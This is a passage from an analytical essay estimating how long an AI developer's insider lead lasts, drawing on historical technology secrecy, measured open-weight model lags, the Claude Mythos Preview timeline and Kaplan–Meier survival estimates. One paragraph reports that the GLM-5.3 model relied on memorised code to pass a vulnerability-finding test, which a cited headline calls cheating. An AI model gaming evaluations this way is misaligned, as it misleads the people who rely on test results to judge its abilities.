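The last column still does not measure the gap between the first country and the second, and the estimates are rough enough that a few put adoption before invention. Even so, a forecast of a country's lead based on the telephone's average lag would be 51 years, although several countries had telephones almost at once.

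The lags have also become much shorter. In Comin and Hobijn's data, countries adopted a technology 4.3 years faster for every decade later that it was invented, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950. This linear trend can't continue for ever, because extending it from the 14-year lag for personal computers would bring the lag to zero for a technology invented in about 2006. Fink and colleagues instead estimate that the lag falls by about 1.1% for each later year of invention, which halves it every 62 years. For technologies invented after 1990, it falls by 5.7% a year, which halves it every 12 years, but the only such technologies in their data are three generations of mobile network. The latest, 4G, had an average lag of two years.

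Fink and colleagues explain that adoption takes time because people must learn new skills, businesses must reorganise, and governments and companies must build infrastructure. Cars needed roads, petrol stations and repair shops. These delays occur even when nobody keeps the technology secret. But an insider AI advantage ends as soon as outsiders have an equivalent, even if most businesses take another twenty years to use AI well.

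### British textile machinery

Britain tried to keep its textile technology to itself. Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, describes an act of 1696 that banned the export of machines for making silk stockings. Parliament later banned skilled workers from taking their trades abroad, and *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists further acts on textile technology from 1749 to 1786.

Richard Arkwright patented his cotton-spinning machine in 1769 and soon installed it in a water-powered mill at Cromford in Derbyshire. By 1784 the German merchant Johann Gottfried Brügelmann had a mill near Düsseldorf with copies of Arkwright's machines. In a more famous case, Samuel Slater, who had worked with the machines in England, left for the United States in 1789. According to a history textbook from Macmillan, he reproduced them a year later for Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant. Other British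 mechanics disguised themselves as labourers to leave the country, and by 1812 at least 300 of them were working around Philadelphia.

The ban on emigration was nearly impossible to enforce. According to Hansard, a parliamentary committee found in 1824 that many skilled artisans had gone abroad anyway and that no new law was likely to stop them. Parliament repealed the ban that year but kept the one on exporting machinery, which smugglers evaded by taking machines apart and shipping the pieces separately. One witness boasted that he could export Edinburgh Castle that way, according to Hansard's report of a later debate. Parts seized by customs officers were useless without the rest, so the owners could often buy them back for very little.

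William Gladstone, who ran the Board of Trade, persuaded Parliament to lift the remaining ban in 1843. He argued in the House of Commons that it barely protected British manufacturers. Foreign-built machines cost 20% to 30% more than British ones, but a foreign buyer of a British machine would have to pay about as much extra in transport and import duties. Lifting the ban would therefore save that buyer only 5% to 10%. Machinery accounted for at most 5% of the value of the finished goods, so the saving came to

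5% × (5% to 10%) = 0.25% to 0.5%

of what the goods were worth.

When Gladstone made the government's case for repealing the export ban, Lord Stanhope pointed out that if smugglers could already export whatever they liked, repeal could hardly bring machine makers much new business. The ban does seem to have had some effect. Machine makers told Gladstone that relaxing it would bring Lancashire at least £300,000 of orders, compared with a tenth of that otherwise. But the ban also helped to create a competitor, because many of the lost customers went to Belgium, whose exports of machinery rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, an unusually busy year.

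The case gives three very different durations:

- The export bans lasted 147 years, from 1696 to 1843.
- Britain had Arkwright's machine to itself for about 15 years, from the 1769 patent to Brügelmann's mill. Counting to Slater's machines in 1790 gives 21 years.
- Britain stayed ahead in the industry for more than a century. Its exports of cotton cloth did not peak until 1913, almost 130 years after Brügelmann opened his mill.

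The ban's dates are the easiest to establish, but it continued for decades after the knowledge had spread, as did GCHQ's secrecy about public-key cryptography. The 15 years is the best estimate of how long the knowledge was exclusive, though the bans may not be the only reason it lasted that long. Jeremy finds in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* that market forces and technical constraints also affected when Philadelphia's entrepreneurs acquired the machines.

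The third duration, the century-long lead, belonged to Britain as a whole rather than to Arkwright. His patent on the spinning machine expired in 1783, and after that any British manufacturer could build one. An AI developer is much more like Arkwright's firm than like Britain, so Britain's lead would be a bad precedent for how long the developer's advantage lasts.

### Jeffrey Ding's diffusion argument

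The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers an explanation of how Britain could stay ahead even after losing its secrets. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through the whole economy, whether or not the country invented it. The usual view, which an IMF review (2024) calls the leading sectors theory, is that the first country to adopt a disruptive technology in key industries becomes dominant.

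*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews by different authors, goes through Ding's main cases. Britain's trade associations supported a large class of engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, so factories across the country mechanised quickly. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States spread machine tools and basic chemical processes through more of its industries and overtook Britain. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread faster through the American economy, and American productivity boomed in the 1990s.

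Japan is the most persuasive case, because the leading sectors theory predicted Japan would overtake the United States and it didn't. Ding also tests his theory on a larger group of countries. In his review, Daniel Drezner accepts that earlier scholars paid too little attention to diffusion, but complains that Ding's theory is only useful in retrospect, since nobody can be sure which new technologies will prove general-purpose.

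If Ding is right, a developer that restricts its best model to a few hundred staff will miss most of the economic benefit, because that benefit comes from thousands of businesses working out how to use the technology. A rival could gain more by selling a slightly weaker model widely, which adds to the competitive pressure on developers to release their models. A long advantage could also be worth less economically than its length suggests.

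The argument applies much less well to capabilities that are valuable even when only a few people have them. A team that can use a model to find zero-day vulnerabilities doesn't need the rest of the economy to adopt it, and neither does a developer using AI to speed up its own research. Ding explains which countries became more productive over decades, not what a small group could do in six months.

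Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it can replace workers and so drive its own diffusion. They don't answer the question, but it matters for Ding's theory because he thinks a shortage of people with the right engineering skills slows adoption, and a sufficiently capable model could supply those skills. Insiders could then get more of the benefit without sharing the technology, and businesses could adopt it faster once they had access.

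### Applying these durations to a company

A forecast that an insider AI advantage will last decades is justified only if whatever delayed the average country in adopting earlier technologies will also delay the developer's closest rival. That seems unlikely, because rival developers already have engineers, data centres and customers, whereas a country adopting electricity in 1900 might have had no power stations and few electricians.

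Another problem is that people decide which technologies are general-purpose after seeing how widely they spread. If one group had kept an invention to itself permanently, nobody would have put it on the list of general-purpose technologies. Forecasters can therefore use the list to estimate how long widespread technologies took to spread, but not how often a holder manages to keep an invention from spreading.

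Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a company should be better than a country at keeping secrets. He says Britain's failure to hoard its technology is unsurprising because "Entire economies are a lot more leaky than AI projects." In his simple model, each AI project can use every public innovation as well as the ones it has kept secret. If the leading project makes 12 secret innovations a year and the second makes 10, the leader is 6 innovations ahead after three years, however many public innovations the rest of the world makes.

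Leaks limit that gap. If every secret gets out after a year, the leader in this example never has more than 2 extra innovations. The model therefore doesn't imply a lead of decades unless secrets last a very long time. Kokotajlo is probably right that secrets have fewer ways to escape from a company than from a country. But companies leak too. Mansfield found that details of industrial inventions got out within about a year, which is better evidence about companies than anything that happened to Britain as a whole.

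AI's generality is a more promising reason to expect a long lead. A rival that copies a single-purpose technology, such as a bomb, has caught up, but a rival to a general-purpose model might match it at programming and remain behind in dozens of other uses. Countries can likewise adopt a technology and still lag in using it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), by Comin and Mestieri, separates when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively the country then uses it. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do, and cars only about 24% as intensively.

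How much generality lengthens a lead depends on whether a rival gains the capabilities separately or together. Suppose a model has *n* capabilities that nobody else has, and rivals match each one independently, with a constant chance per month and an average wait of *m* months. The average wait for the first match is *m*/*n*, while the average wait until rivals have matched all of them is

*m*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*).

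If an insider has ten capabilities and each takes six months on average to match, rivals match the first in under three weeks but take about 18 months to match all ten. If one rival model instead matches all ten at once, the whole lead lasts six months on average.

Language models are probably closer to the second case, because one training process produces most of their abilities. But some of a developer's capabilities could depend on private data or specialised training, and rivals might take much longer to match those. A question that treats the advantage as over once rivals match two of three benchmarks would not measure this remaining lead, so a forecaster who cares about a particular capability should ask about it separately.

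## The record of frontier AI leads

Earlier AI models are the closest precedents for an insider AI advantage, and their leads have been shorter than those of the other precedents, except for some trading edges. Rivals have usually matched a frontier model within a year of its release, and often in a few months. Measurements of these leads are unusually detailed, but nearly all start from the model's public release.

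### How Epoch AI calculates a lag

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores about 126 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. In an October 2025 study, Epoch AI found that open-weight models reached the same scores as closed models an average of 3.5 months later (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), counting only scores that both had reached. Individual gaps varied much more. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model for part of 2024.

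For 2026, Epoch AI changed how it measures the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag for each day is the time since that date, and it averaged four months over the period.

Epoch AI's estimate of the lag is considerably shorter because it counts only statistically significant gaps. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and it treats an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of them. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so on the scores alone Kimi K2.6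 was at least five months behind. But both scores are uncertain by several points, and if Kimi K2.6 counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro, its lag is shorter. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

Six months also fits better with the size of the gap. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, closing the gap takes

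8/14 × 12 ≈ 7 months.

Forecasts of when outsiders will have a model that is really as good should therefore start from six or seven months instead of four.

The gap between the top two developers is much shorter, at least for released models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out on November 18, 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 outscored it by a fraction of a point 23 days later. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7 two weeks later. These differences are far smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the two companies were probably about level throughout.

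### Government tests and private benchmarks

Two government bodies have made their own measurements. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields. Epoch AI has also published newer results on particular skills. Its *Open-weight models* includes a result from a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the index that covers only cyber capabilities.

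| Measurement | Period or date | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, five fields | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI, cyber | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, cyber | Models released April to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
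| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Barry, cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from November 2025. The lag may therefore be longer for long tasks, though AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such tests. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

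Open-weight models tend to do worse on benchmarks with unpublished questions than on public ones. Epoch AI thinks their developers probably tune them harder to the public tests. If so, Epoch AI's own figures understate the gap. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in CAISI's private testing than DeepSeek's own report suggested.

The security company Irregular found a related problem in GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next model. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code the model had memorised helped in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models also used memorised code, so the result is evidence that public material inflates scores, but weaker evidence that it inflates the scores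 of open-weight models more.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, criticise CAISI's eight-month estimate. They point out that three of its nine benchmarks explain most of the gap. One of the three is private to CAISI, CAISI ran only part of another on DeepSeek's model, and it scored the third differently from the public leaderboard. On Epoch AI's index, they put the gap at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. They also object that both organisations test models with very simple software instead of the coding tools that the models trained with. Brand thinks open-weight models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does, so they disagree about what better tests would show. Until someone runs those tests, four to eight months is a reasonable range for the lag after public release.

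### Claude Mythos Preview, date by date

Mythos Preview is the best case for checking these averages, because Anthropic published the date its staff first used it. About a month later, a misconfigured company website revealed the model's existence, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced the model and gave access to Project Glasswing, a group of more than 40 technology companies that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks later. In June, Anthropic made a model of the same class generally available, and in August, Zhipu released GLM-5.3.

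| Event | Date in 2026 | Time since staff first used an early version | Time since announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to Glasswing partners | April 7 | 1.4 months | None |
| GPT-5.5 released | April 23 | 1.9 months | 0.5 months |
| Mythos-class model generally released | June 9 | 3.4 months | 2.1 months |
| GLM-5.3 released | By August 17 | 5.7 months | 4.3 months |

Which row marks the end of the advantage depends on what counts as equivalent. *How good is Mythos?* found that GPT-5.5 had essentially tied with Mythos Preview in cyber capabilities on the tests available in May. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in two. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model has to trigger known software flaws from a description.

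Under the scoring rule proposed earlier, an advantage ends when a public model matches the insiders' model on two of three named benchmarks. Suppose a forecaster had named CyberGym, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (varied tasks in a command line) and BrowseComp (finding obscure information on the web). GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 82% for Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 90.1% on BrowseComp, compared with 86.9%. If the two versions of GPT-5.5 count as one model, the advantage ended on April 23, after 58 days. If the forecaster had instead chosen Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) and SWE-bench Pro (programming), the advantage would have lasted longer, because those were among Mythos Preview's best results.

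The June release didn't clearly end the advantage in cyber capabilities either. Two days later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) still discussed public access to the Mythos family's full abilities as a hypothetical.

By August an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had matched at least one of those abilities. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports Anthropic's comparison on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Anthropic made the comparison while arguing that GLM-5.3 was dangerous, so it had a reason to emphasise tests on which the model did well.

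GLM-5.3 was probably still behind Mythos Preview at long attacks. It completed three of Irregular's 13 multistage scenarios at least once, so its success rate was at most about 23%. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs on the same benchmark, though Irregular may not have used the same scenarios both times. GPT-5.2 was the first closed model to make this kind of progress, in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. An open-weight model therefore matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits within six months of Mythos Preview's first internal use, but perhaps not at carrying out a whole attack.

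### Seven months ahead, or a few weeks

Analysts disagreed widely about how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI estimated 7 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and put GPT-5.5 at 3 months ahead. *How good is Mythos?* put Mythos Preview only 0.75 months ahead, with a 90th-percentile estimate of 2.6 months, and GPT-5.5 at 1.36 months ahead.

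Much of the disagreement is about which version of the model the testers used. Anthropic gave some evaluators an early version and gave Glasswing partners a much stronger one in April. Epoch AI agrees that GPT-5.5 was very close to the early version. In later tests, the April version completed AISI's harder simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

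The estimates also used different benchmarks. When a benchmark is saturated, most models already score near the top, so a much better model can gain only a few points. The smaller estimate relies heavily on CyberGym, which *How good is Mythos?* treats as far from saturated. Epoch AI considers CyberGym nearly saturated, partly because about 5% of its descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw. Epoch AI's estimate also includes ExploitBench and ExploitGym, newer tests with more room for improvement. Its higher figure seems more reliable for the April version's skill at writing exploits, but it doesn't show a similar jump in finding flaws. Glasswing partners did find many more flaws, but partly because they spent much more on the search.

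The dispute is smaller for general capabilities. Anthropic published a chart that put Mythos Preview five to seven months ahead of trend, but the chart included only Anthropic's models. *How good is Mythos?* compared Mythos Preview with every developer's models and reduced the estimate to one or two months. That comparison still isn't quite fair, because it dates Mythos Preview by its announcement and the other models by their general release.

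The April version was seven months ahead of trend, but its lead over rivals could be shorter because they can be ahead of trend too. The trend is a line through the best earlier models. A rival that stayed exactly on it would have matched the April version in about November 2026, while one that stayed three months ahead of it, as GPT-5.5 was, would have done so in about August.

### Scoring the April forecasts

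Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, made the clearest forecast. On the day of the announcement, he told Platformer that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up in "bug finding". He said every ransomware gang would then be able to find and weaponize flaws.

His six months ended in early October. He was roughly right if he meant that open-weight models would catch up with the closed models of April. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits in August, and Epoch AI later used it to create working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. But Barry still found a gap of six to seven months between open-weight models and the best closed models of October, so the forecast was wrong if it meant that the two would be level by then.

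But Stamos mentioned finding bugs, which is harder to score. Epoch AI knows of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code. Zhipu claims that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects and beat newer American models on CyberGym, but SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that it did worse on other security and coding tests. Open-weight models may already have been close in April. The startup AISLE claims that even small ones could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw in code that someone has already singled out is easier than finding it in a whole program, so the claim doesn't settle whether open-weight models were close.

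Anthropic predicted that it would "not be long" before such capabilities spread. This prediction is too vague to score, though GPT-5.5 arrived 16 days later. In late June, Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had already closed the gap. AISI's results suggest he was too early, since the best open-weight model it had tested by July matched closed models from before Mythos Preview. AISI warned that the four-to-seven-month lag it reported did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the jump in April. They matched part of that jump within about four months, at the short end of AISI's range.

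Most forecasters of the Soviet bomb expected it to take longer than it did, whereas Stamos's forecast was close. He was forecasting something that had happened repeatedly in the previous three years, while nobody had seen a nuclear monopoly end before.

### Correcting for internal use

Published lags start at public release, so a forecaster has to add the earlier period of internal use. If staff start using a model *w* months before its public release, and an open-weight model matches it *L* months after that release, the insiders' lead over users of open-weight models is *w* + *L* months.

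Few developers publish enough dates to calculate *w*. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 1.4 months before the company's partners did, and 3.4 months before the public got a model of the same class. For o3, *w* was at least 3.8 months, the time from OpenAI's announcement of the model to its release. Outside experts were testing GPT-4 about seven months before launch. These delays are probably longer than usual, because people write about a delay when it is unusual. *How good is Mythos?* says that a few companies commonly get a model weeks before everyone else, which suggests that ordinary models have at least a short delay too.

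A reasonable estimate of *w* is one to four months for a model the developer intends to release. Adding this to a lag of four to eight months gives insiders a lead of 5 to 12 months over users of open-weight models. The 5.7 months between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3 is near the bottom of that range, and it applies only to exploit writing. It may also be slightly too long, because the version staff began using in February was weaker than the one GLM-5.3 matched.

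The correction works differently for a lead over another developer, because that developer's staff also use their models early. If the leader's staff wait *w*₁ months for a public release and the rival's staff wait *w*₂, the lead between the two groups of staff is

(rival's release date − leader's release date) + *w*₁ − *w*₂.

The first term is 16 days for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, counting from Mythos Preview's release to Glasswing partners. If OpenAI's staff, like Anthropic's, had their model for 1.4 months before its release, Anthropic's staff were 16 days ahead. If OpenAI's staff had GPT-5.5 for more than 58 days before its release, they were ahead. OpenAI hasn't published when its staff got the model, so even in this well-documented case nobody outside the companies can be certain which staff were ahead.

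Some models have not been released, so they have no release date to correct. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 722 mathematics papers written by a model it had not released. Reuters reported a few days earlier that the company had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index omits such models and may therefore understate the gap. For an unreleased model, *w* is still growing, so an estimate of one to four months based on released models would be misleading.

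### A period of open publication

All of these leads come from 2023 to 2026, when developers sold access to most of their best models, researchers published many of their methods, and staff moved freely between companies. Commercial release helps followers because a rival can put thousands of questions to a released model and train its own model on the answers, a technique called *distillation*. A rival can't distill a model that only the developer's staff can use. Epoch AI has discussed distillation and talent as ways for Chinese and open-weight developers to keep up, but none of the measured lags separates their effect from that of the follower's own research.

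A developer that kept its best model internal, published nothing about it and stopped staff from leaving would probably have a longer lead than those in this record, though how much longer is unclear. Rivals would still have their own researchers and chips, and GPT-5.5 came out too soon after Mythos Preview for OpenAI to have built it by copying a model it first saw in April. Being unable to distill the leader's model might therefore matter little to close competitors, but it could matter a great deal to open-weight developers, who have been months behind.

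The open-weight lag also depends on whether companies such as Zhipu publish their models' parameters. If Zhipu had kept GLM-5.3's parameters private, the measured lag would have been longer, even though Zhipu's staff would have had the same model. A government ban on publishing models with strong cyber capabilities would also lengthen it.

The record also has fewer independent cases than daily measurements. Epoch AI's average for 2026 covers 148 days, but only a few models, made by a handful of companies, were the best open-weight model available during that time. The record contains no period in which AI systems did most of the research behind the next model.

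## Computing a base rate from an incomplete record

To make the earlier cases comparable, the table below ends eleven of them at the same event, when a rival first matched the advantage. Each duration starts at first use or at the nearest dated event, such as the public release of Gemini 3 Pro, the patent on Arkwright's machine or the invention of the forceps.

| Case | Class | Start | First match by a rival | Years |
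|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | AI models | November 2025 | OpenAI, December 2025 | 0.06 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | AI models | February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2026 | 0.16 |
| Chlorine gas | Weapons and codes | April 1915 | Britain, September 1915 | 0.4 |
| Tanks | Weapons and codes | September 1916 | Germany, March 1918 | 1.5 |
| HMS Dreadnought | Weapons and codes | December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 2.8 |
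| Atomic bomb | Nuclear | July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4.1 |
| Ultra | Weapons and codes | January 1940 | None by May 1945 | More than 5.3 |
| Arkwright's spinning machine | General-purpose technologies | 1769 | Brügelmann, 1784 | 15 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | Weapons and codes | 1974 | Academics, 1990 | 16 |
| Stealth aircraft | Weapons and codes | 1983 | China, 2017 | 34 |
| Chamberlen forceps | Industry | About 1600 | Other practitioners, 1720s | About 120 |

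Each case must have its own start and end dates, so averages such as the one Agarwal and Gort calculated for 46 products don't qualify. The set also excludes GCHQ's public-key cryptography, because the agency does not seem to have used it while no one else had it. Medallion is excluded because its lead was a renewed one, and the set now contains no trading edges.

The median of the eleven is 4.1 years. This is the atomic bomb's own duration, so the agreement between the pooled figure and the nuclear precedent is a coincidence. The medians for each class are much further apart:

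| Class | Cases | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | 2 | About six weeks |
| Weapons and codes | 6 | 4 to 9.4 years, depending on how long Ultra would have lasted |
| Nuclear | 1 | 4.1 years |
| General-purpose technologies | 1 | 15 years |
| Industry | 1 | About 120 years |

Removing a single case can change the pooled median substantially. It falls to about 3.5 years without stealth aircraft, or without any other case where the advantage lasted longer than it did for the atomic bomb. If chlorine or any other case shorter than the bomb is removed instead, the median rises to between 4.7 and 9.6 years. That range is wide because no case is known to have ended between 4.1 and 15 years, and Ultra's advantage could have ended any time after 5.3 years. If the full set is kept and mustard gas is added, which France matched after 11 months, the median falls to about 3.5 years.

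The median is still much less sensitive to any single case than the mean. Even with Ultra entered as 5.3 years, the mean is 18 years, and removing the forceps case lowers it to 8.

Changing two or three cases at once shifts the median more. If a forecaster leaves out both AI models, the median is at least 5.3 years and could be as high as 15. If the forecaster keeps them and adds the three shortest of Bostrom's technology races (satellites, human spaceflight and intercontinental missiles), the median is about 2.2 years. Either choice would look reasonable to a reader who saw only the final list, so a forecaster should write down the rule for including cases before calculating anything.

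### Three distortions

Any such table omits secrets that nobody ever revealed. This normally skews the recorded durations short, because the longer a secret lasts, the less likely it is to have come out yet. But the table can also omit very short cases, such as when a rival matched a capability after a month and both sides kept quiet.

More AI cases may be missing from the record in future. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found little public information about how developers use their models internally, but found that they sometimes use them for long periods before release. For example, Voice Engine, OpenAI's system for imitating voices, was available inside the company for over a year. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question, half expected developers to keep models capable of AI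 research internal and only 20% expected public release. One interviewee thought that developers would sell cheaper models trained on the outputs of a stronger one that they never release. Outsiders would then see a normal series of product launches and be unable to date the stronger model.

Historians also tend to remember consequential cases, such as the Chamberlens, and this usually makes the recorded durations too long. For weapons, it could make them too short, because the most consequential weapons also gave rivals the strongest reason to catch up.

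Finally, some cases are *censored*, meaning that the advantage is still running or stopped before a rival matched it. Entering Ultra as 5.3 years treats the end of the war as if Germany had matched British codebreaking, which makes the duration too short. Leaving out unfinished cases also makes the average too short. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* explains the same bias in hospital data. If researchers count only the patients whose outcome they know, recently infected patients enter the data only if their stay was short, so the average comes out too low.

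The hospital problem is worst early in an outbreak, when most cases are recent. Most frontier models are also only a few years old, so a list of models that rivals have already matched contains mainly quick matches. A lead that began in 2025 cannot yet have lasted ten years, however slow the rivals are.

### Counting the unfinished cases

A *survival function*, S(*t*), gives the probability that an advantage lasts longer than *t*. The Kaplan–Meier method is the standard way to estimate it with censored cases. *Survival Analysis Part I* explains that each case contributes to the calculation for as long as it is known to be event-free. Ultra counts as a surviving advantage for 5.3 years and then leaves the calculation without counting as a match.

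We start with S = 1 and work through the durations from shortest to longest. At each match, we multiply S by the fraction of the cases still running that survived it. When a case is censored, we leave S unchanged but subtract the case from the number still running.

| Years | Case | Still running just before | Multiply by | S(*t*) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | Gemini 3 Pro | 11 | 10/11 | 0.91 |
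| 0.16 | Mythos Preview | 10 | 9/10 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | Chlorine gas | 9 | 8/9 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | Tanks | 8 | 7/8 | 0.64 |
| 2.8 | Dreadnought | 7 | 6/7 | 0.55 |
| 4.1 | Atomic bomb | 6 | 5/6 | 0.45 |
| 5.3 | Ultra (censored) | 5 | No change | 0.45 |
| 15 | Arkwright's machine | 4 | 3/4 | 0.34 |
| 16 | Differential cryptanalysis | 3 | 2/3 | 0.23 |
| 34 | Stealth aircraft | 2 | 1/2 | 0.11 |
| 120 | Forceps | 1 | 0 | 0 |

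The median is the time at which S(*t*) first falls to 0.5 or below, which is again 4.1 years. The table also shows that about 73% of advantages lasted more than six months, the same share lasted more than a year, and 64% lasted more than two years.

Ultra has more effect on the estimates for long-lasting advantages. The estimated chance that an advantage lasts more than ten years is 45%, but it would be 40% if we dropped Ultra and 36% if we counted it as matched in May 1945. Stealth also affects the long-term estimates. If China's J-20 isn't a true match, stealth is a censored case that has run for about 43 years. The median would stay at 4.1 years, but the chance of an advantage lasting more than 40 years would rise from 11% to 23%.

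The method assumes that a censored case would have lasted about as long as the other cases that had survived to that point. This is doubtful for Ultra, because Germany was collapsing by 1945 and could not match British codebreaking. Ultra's advantage might well have lasted longer than the average for those cases.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used the same method on a much better sample. The research organisation RAND obtained records of 207 exploits, programs that use software flaws, from a private group that the report calls BUSBY. The records cover 2002 to 2016 and include many exploits whose flaws were still secret. For the 127 exploits that suited the analysis, the median time until somebody else found and disclosed the flaw was 5.07 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.71 to 7.55 years. A quarter lasted about a year and a half or less, and another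 quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

Ablon and Bogart could not calculate a mean lifetime from the Kaplan–Meier curve, because so many flaws were still secret that the curve never reached zero. They therefore fitted an exponential distribution, in which an old secret is as likely to end in the next year as a new one. The fitted mean was 6.9 years, which implies that about 13% of surviving secrets end each year.

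The exploits can't simply be added to the eleven cases, because their end event is public disclosure instead of a match. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of keeping flaws secret worry more about foreign agencies that find the same flaw and also keep it secret.

### Secrets missing altogether

Kaplan–Meier can handle Ultra because we know that Ultra existed and how long it lasted. A secret that nobody has revealed has no row in the data, so we never count it among the secrets still running. A sample missing such cases is called a *truncated sample*, and a Kaplan–Meier estimate from one describes only the secrets that came out.

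The size of the error can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose that secrets last an exponentially distributed time with mean *m*, and that historians only ever learn of those that end within *W* years. The share that ends in time is 1 − e^(−*W*/*m*). The average duration among those is

(1/(1 − e^(−*W*/*m*))) × ∫₀^*W* *t* (1/*m*) e^(−*t*/*m*) d*t* = *m* − *W*/(e^(*W*/*m*) − 1).

With a true mean of 20 years and a window of 30, the observed mean is

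20 − 30/(e^1.5 − 1) ≈ 11.4 years.

The missing 22% of secrets are the ones that lasted longest, so the record understates the true mean duration by about 43%.

This calculation assumes that every secret had the full 30 years to come out. If new secrets instead began at a steady rate throughout those 30 years, the later ones would have had less time, and the observed mean would fall to about 7.8 years.

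Running the formula backwards to recover the true mean from the observed one works poorly when secrets last a long time compared with the window. A true mean of 200 years gives an observed mean of 14.6 years, only about three years more than a true mean of 20 years does. No true mean gives an observed mean above 15 years, half the window. A small sample could easily be off by three years by chance, so it could not distinguish secrets that last decades from secrets that last centuries.

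Epidemiologists have the same problem and can sometimes correct it. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* reports a mean incubation period for 65 early COVID-19 cases of 3.49 days without a correction for truncation and 4.69 days with one. But few incubation periods were longer than the seven weeks the data covered, whereas secrets can easily outlast the period for which historians have records.

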